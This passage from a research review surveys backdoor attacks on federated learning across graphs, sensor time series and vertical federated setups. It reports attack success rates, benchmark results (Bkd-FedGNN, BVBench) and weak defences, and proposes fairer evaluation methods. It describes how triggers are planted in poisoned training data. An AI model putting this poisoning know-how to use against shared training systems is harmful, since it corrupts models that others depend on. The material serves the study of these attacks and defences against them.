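Single pieces of the trigger often worked about as well as the complete trigger, even when the attacker had trained only on the complete one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network learns each piece separately because the pieces lie at random places in the graph. The network may instead learn to respond to any dense cluster of nodes, since all the pieces are random graphs of the same size and density. Testing the model with a random subgraph that no attacker had used would help decide between these explanations.

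FoolsGold stopped neither attack, but this is weak evidence in the single-attacker case, because FoolsGold looks for clients with similar updates and the lone attacker had no partners. The printed pseudocode also has an error that could affect reimplementations. It sets a flag when it reaches a malicious client and never clears it, so honest clients later in the loop would poison their data too. The researchers' own code may not have this error.

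### A benchmark for graph attacks

*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) covers far more conditions. The benchmark separates generating a trigger from inserting it into a graph, so researchers can vary one without the other. It includes 13 datasets from six domains and 13 experimental factors, with 1,725 configurations and more than 8,000 tests, or about five per configuration.

The factors include the number of attackers, the time of the attack, the poisoning rate, the division of data, and the trigger's size, type and position. Position means something different in a graph than in an image, since an attacker could, for example, put the trigger on well-connected nodes or on isolated ones.

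The benchmark also covers node classification, where the model labels individual nodes, such as the users of a social network. Attacks are more plausible here, because connecting a few fake accounts to a user's account may be much easier than rewiring a fifth of a molecule. Dividing the data among clients is also more complicated, because two clients can hold overlapping parts of one large graph. Liu and colleagues include the amount of overlap as a factor.

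Graph attacks can also use optimised triggers. Lian and colleagues list Opt-GDBA, introduced in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, as using optimised subgraphs, with half the clients sampled in each round and 20% malicious. They found no period of honest training after the attack, so its persistence is unknown. Optimising these triggers poses a similar problem to optimising text triggers, because an edge is either present or absent and can't change by a small amount.

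### Triggers spread over time

In a recording, the trigger might be a short tone, an extra jolt in motion data or a small pulse in a heart trace. A recording can start at any moment, so a trigger that works only in the third second may fall at the wrong time. The attacker also has to keep readings from different sensors consistent. A sharp turn of a phone should affect both its rotation sensor and its accelerometer, so changing only one of them could look suspicious.

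Abad and colleagues extended DBA's idea to time-based data in *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* (2024). Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate through brief pulses, and these networks suit sensors that report changes as they happen instead of recording complete frames. Each attacker trains on a trigger in a different time slice of the input, which replaces the patch of pixels that an attacker holds in DBA.

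Lian and colleagues report that the attackers do not need to coordinate during training. Their experiments covered participation rates of 10%, 50% and 100%. The backdoor could disappear if the server selected attackers only early in training, so the timing of their selection matters as much as it does for images. Abad and colleagues tested one defence, STRIP, which blends an input with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. They report no period of training with only honest clients after the attack, and no comparison with the same attackers using the complete trigger.

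Bouchiha and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying Neurotoxin, an attack known from images and text, to smartphone motion data. In a network without a server, the final attack success rate was 74% with the clipping defence SCCLIP, 65% with weak differential privacy and 33% with DeepSight. The trimmed mean and three other defences kept it to 20% or less. UBAR did not fully contain the attack, and it reduced the lowest clean accuracy among honest clients to 76%.

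Bouchiha and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the consistent course that honest updates follow over time, which lets small poisoned updates blend in. The experiment gives little support for this because the data are effectively a table. Each input is a list of 561 features already calculated from the sensor signals, and the network is not designed to use their order. Testing the explanation would require running the same attack on both these features and the raw signals.

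Such features also make it harder to judge whether a trigger is plausible. If one column holds a signal's average and another its maximum, changing them separately can produce a maximum below the average. Adding a movement to the raw signal and recalculating all the features would avoid this and show whether a person carrying the phone could produce the trigger.

### When organisations hold different features

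In the experiments described so far, each client held complete examples with their labels. In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different information about the same people. An insurer might know which customers made claims, while a maker of fitness trackers knows how active they are and a clinic knows their medical history.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe how such a system works. Organisation $i$ uses its own model $f_i$ to turn its data $x_i$ into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The insurer joins the embeddings and uses a final model $F$ to make the prediction:

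$$\hat y=F\left(f_1(x_1)\oplus f_2(x_2)\oplus\dots\oplus f_N(x_N)\right)$$

During training, the insurer tells each organisation how its embedding should change to reduce the error. The other organisations never see the labels and may not know what the model predicts or how many classes it has.

Most image attacks depend on changing labels, but a malicious tracker company can't relabel an active customer as "high risk" because the insurer holds the labels. The company also can't change the medical part of the input. Model replacement has no direct counterpart here because the insurer does not average complete models. Defences such as Krum have no direct counterpart either.

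The company has the advantage of taking part in every training step and every prediction, whereas a phone in ordinary federated learning may be selected only once. It can also put the trigger directly into its embedding, whose values aren't limited the way pixel brightness is. To plant the backdoor, it has to find some examples that probably belong to the target class and add the trigger to their embeddings, so that the final model learns to associate the trigger with that class.

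### What BVBench found

Zhao, Lu and colleagues built BVBench to test nine such attacks and eight defences under common conditions. Five of its six datasets have a realistic division of features. The sixth is CIFAR-10, which earlier papers used by artificially dividing the images between two parties. These are the ASRs for five of the attacks, averaged over target classes:

| Dataset | Parties | Classes | BackSplitVFL | LMP | LFBA | BAEVFL | VILLAIN |
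|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 2 | 10 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 26.3% | 68.1% | 10.0% |
| Satellite, images | 16 | 4 | 100% | 69.4% | 21.1% | 27.5% | 15.1% |
| KUHAR, activity data | 2 | 18 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 3 | 5 | 98.8% | 58.3% | 78.4% | 27.9% | 26.3% |
| Vehicle, tabular | 2 | 3 | 87.6% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| NUSWIDE, tabular | 5 | 2 | 82.0% | 100% | 98.4% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

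Attack success on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to success on the other datasets. LFBA looks weak on CIFAR-10 but has a success rate above 95% on two of the tabular datasets, while LMP's success rate falls from 92.0% on CIFAR-10 to 36.4% on activity data. Attacks could also reduce clean accuracy much more on the realistic datasets. On KUHAR, VILLAIN reduced it from 62.9% to 12.4%.

Some of the lower figures amount to no success. BAEVFL's ASR was 5.56% with 18 classes and 33.33% with three, which is one in 18 and one in three. A model would get these averages if it gave every triggered input the same label regardless of the attacker's target class. This explanation fits one run on Vehicle, in which BAEVFL's ASR for its target dropped from 100% to 0% between consecutive passes through the data and soon returned to 100%.

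Zhao, Lu and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong across datasets. BackSplitVFL is at least a partial exception, since its attack success rate never fell below 72%. But it needs several labelled examples of the target class, which a real attacker might not have. When BackSplitVFL targeted all four Satellite classes at once, its success rate was 100% for the most common class and zero for the others.

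Their objection to the attackers' assumed knowledge is more convincing. All nine attacks need labelled examples or other information about the task, so none would work for an attacker who knows nothing about it. Errors in this information can also weaken an attack. On Vehicle, making 20% of LFBA's labels wrong could cut its ASR by more than 25 points. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with perfect labels.

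This threat model may be too strict for some partnerships. A tracker company would probably know it was working with an insurer, and it might learn about some customers' claims from other sources. Reporting results with no labels, a few labels and many labels would cover more cases than reporting them under a single assumption.

The strong attacks were also easy to detect, because a score based on how unusual an embedding looked could separate their triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The score did much less well on attacks with an ASR below 20%, but those had little effect. A plausible trigger in this setting would have to resemble the organisation's usual embeddings, and no attack had both this resemblance and a high success rate.

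Removing a suspected attacker is harder in vertical federated learning than in ordinary federated learning, because the final model needs an embedding from every party. The defences therefore try to repair predictions, with poor results. On KUHAR, VFLIP cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 20.5% to 6.2% but left clean accuracy at 0.3%. On Vehicle, VFLMonitor cut the ASR from 73.7% to 29.0%, but the model then classified only 31.8% of the triggered inputs correctly.

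### What a fair transfer test must hold fixed

VILLAIN's results show why a transfer test has to start by reproducing the original attack. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was no better than chance under BVBench's common settings, although earlier studies of these attacks often reported more than 80% on that dataset. Its failure on activity data is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing the data, because the settings, the network or the implementation may have caused both failures.

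Researchers should first reproduce a strong result on images with the code they plan to use. They can then change the data and tune the attack as much as they did on images. If the attack loses an essential part in the change, as model replacement does when the rules forbid scaling up the attacker's update, they should report it as a different attack.

The attackers' budget and schedule must also match, as in a fair test of split triggers. Trigger size is harder to match because pixels, columns and nodes are not equivalent. DBA's trigger covers 2.3% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and 6.6% of the columns in a loan record, while the graph trigger for two attackers covers up to 40% of an average graph's nodes.

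Comparisons of attacks across data types would be fairer if their triggers were about equally unusual. To measure this, researchers could train a separate detector on clean data of each type and set each one to flag 5% of ordinary inputs. If the detectors flagged 8% of patched photographs but every loan record containing a trigger, the loan attack would have had a much easier task because its trigger was so unusual. Triggers should also obey the rules of the data, such as the number of bonds an atom can form, and leave the correct label unchanged.

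Raw success rates still aren't comparable when the number of classes differs. If the trigger already succeeds on a share $b$ of inputs with an unpoisoned model, a simple correction is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-b}{1-b}$$

With two classes and $b=50\%$, an ASR of 55% becomes 10%. With ten classes and $b=3\%$, the same ASR becomes about 54%.

Comparing an attack's advantage over plain poisoning is also more informative than comparing its ASR alone. Suppose Neurotoxin retains 60% success on photographs after 100 honest rounds, while plain poisoning with the same trigger retains 30%. If the figures on loan records are 85% and 83%, the backdoor lasts longer on loans, but Neurotoxin's method adds only 2 percentage points there, compared with 30 on photographs.
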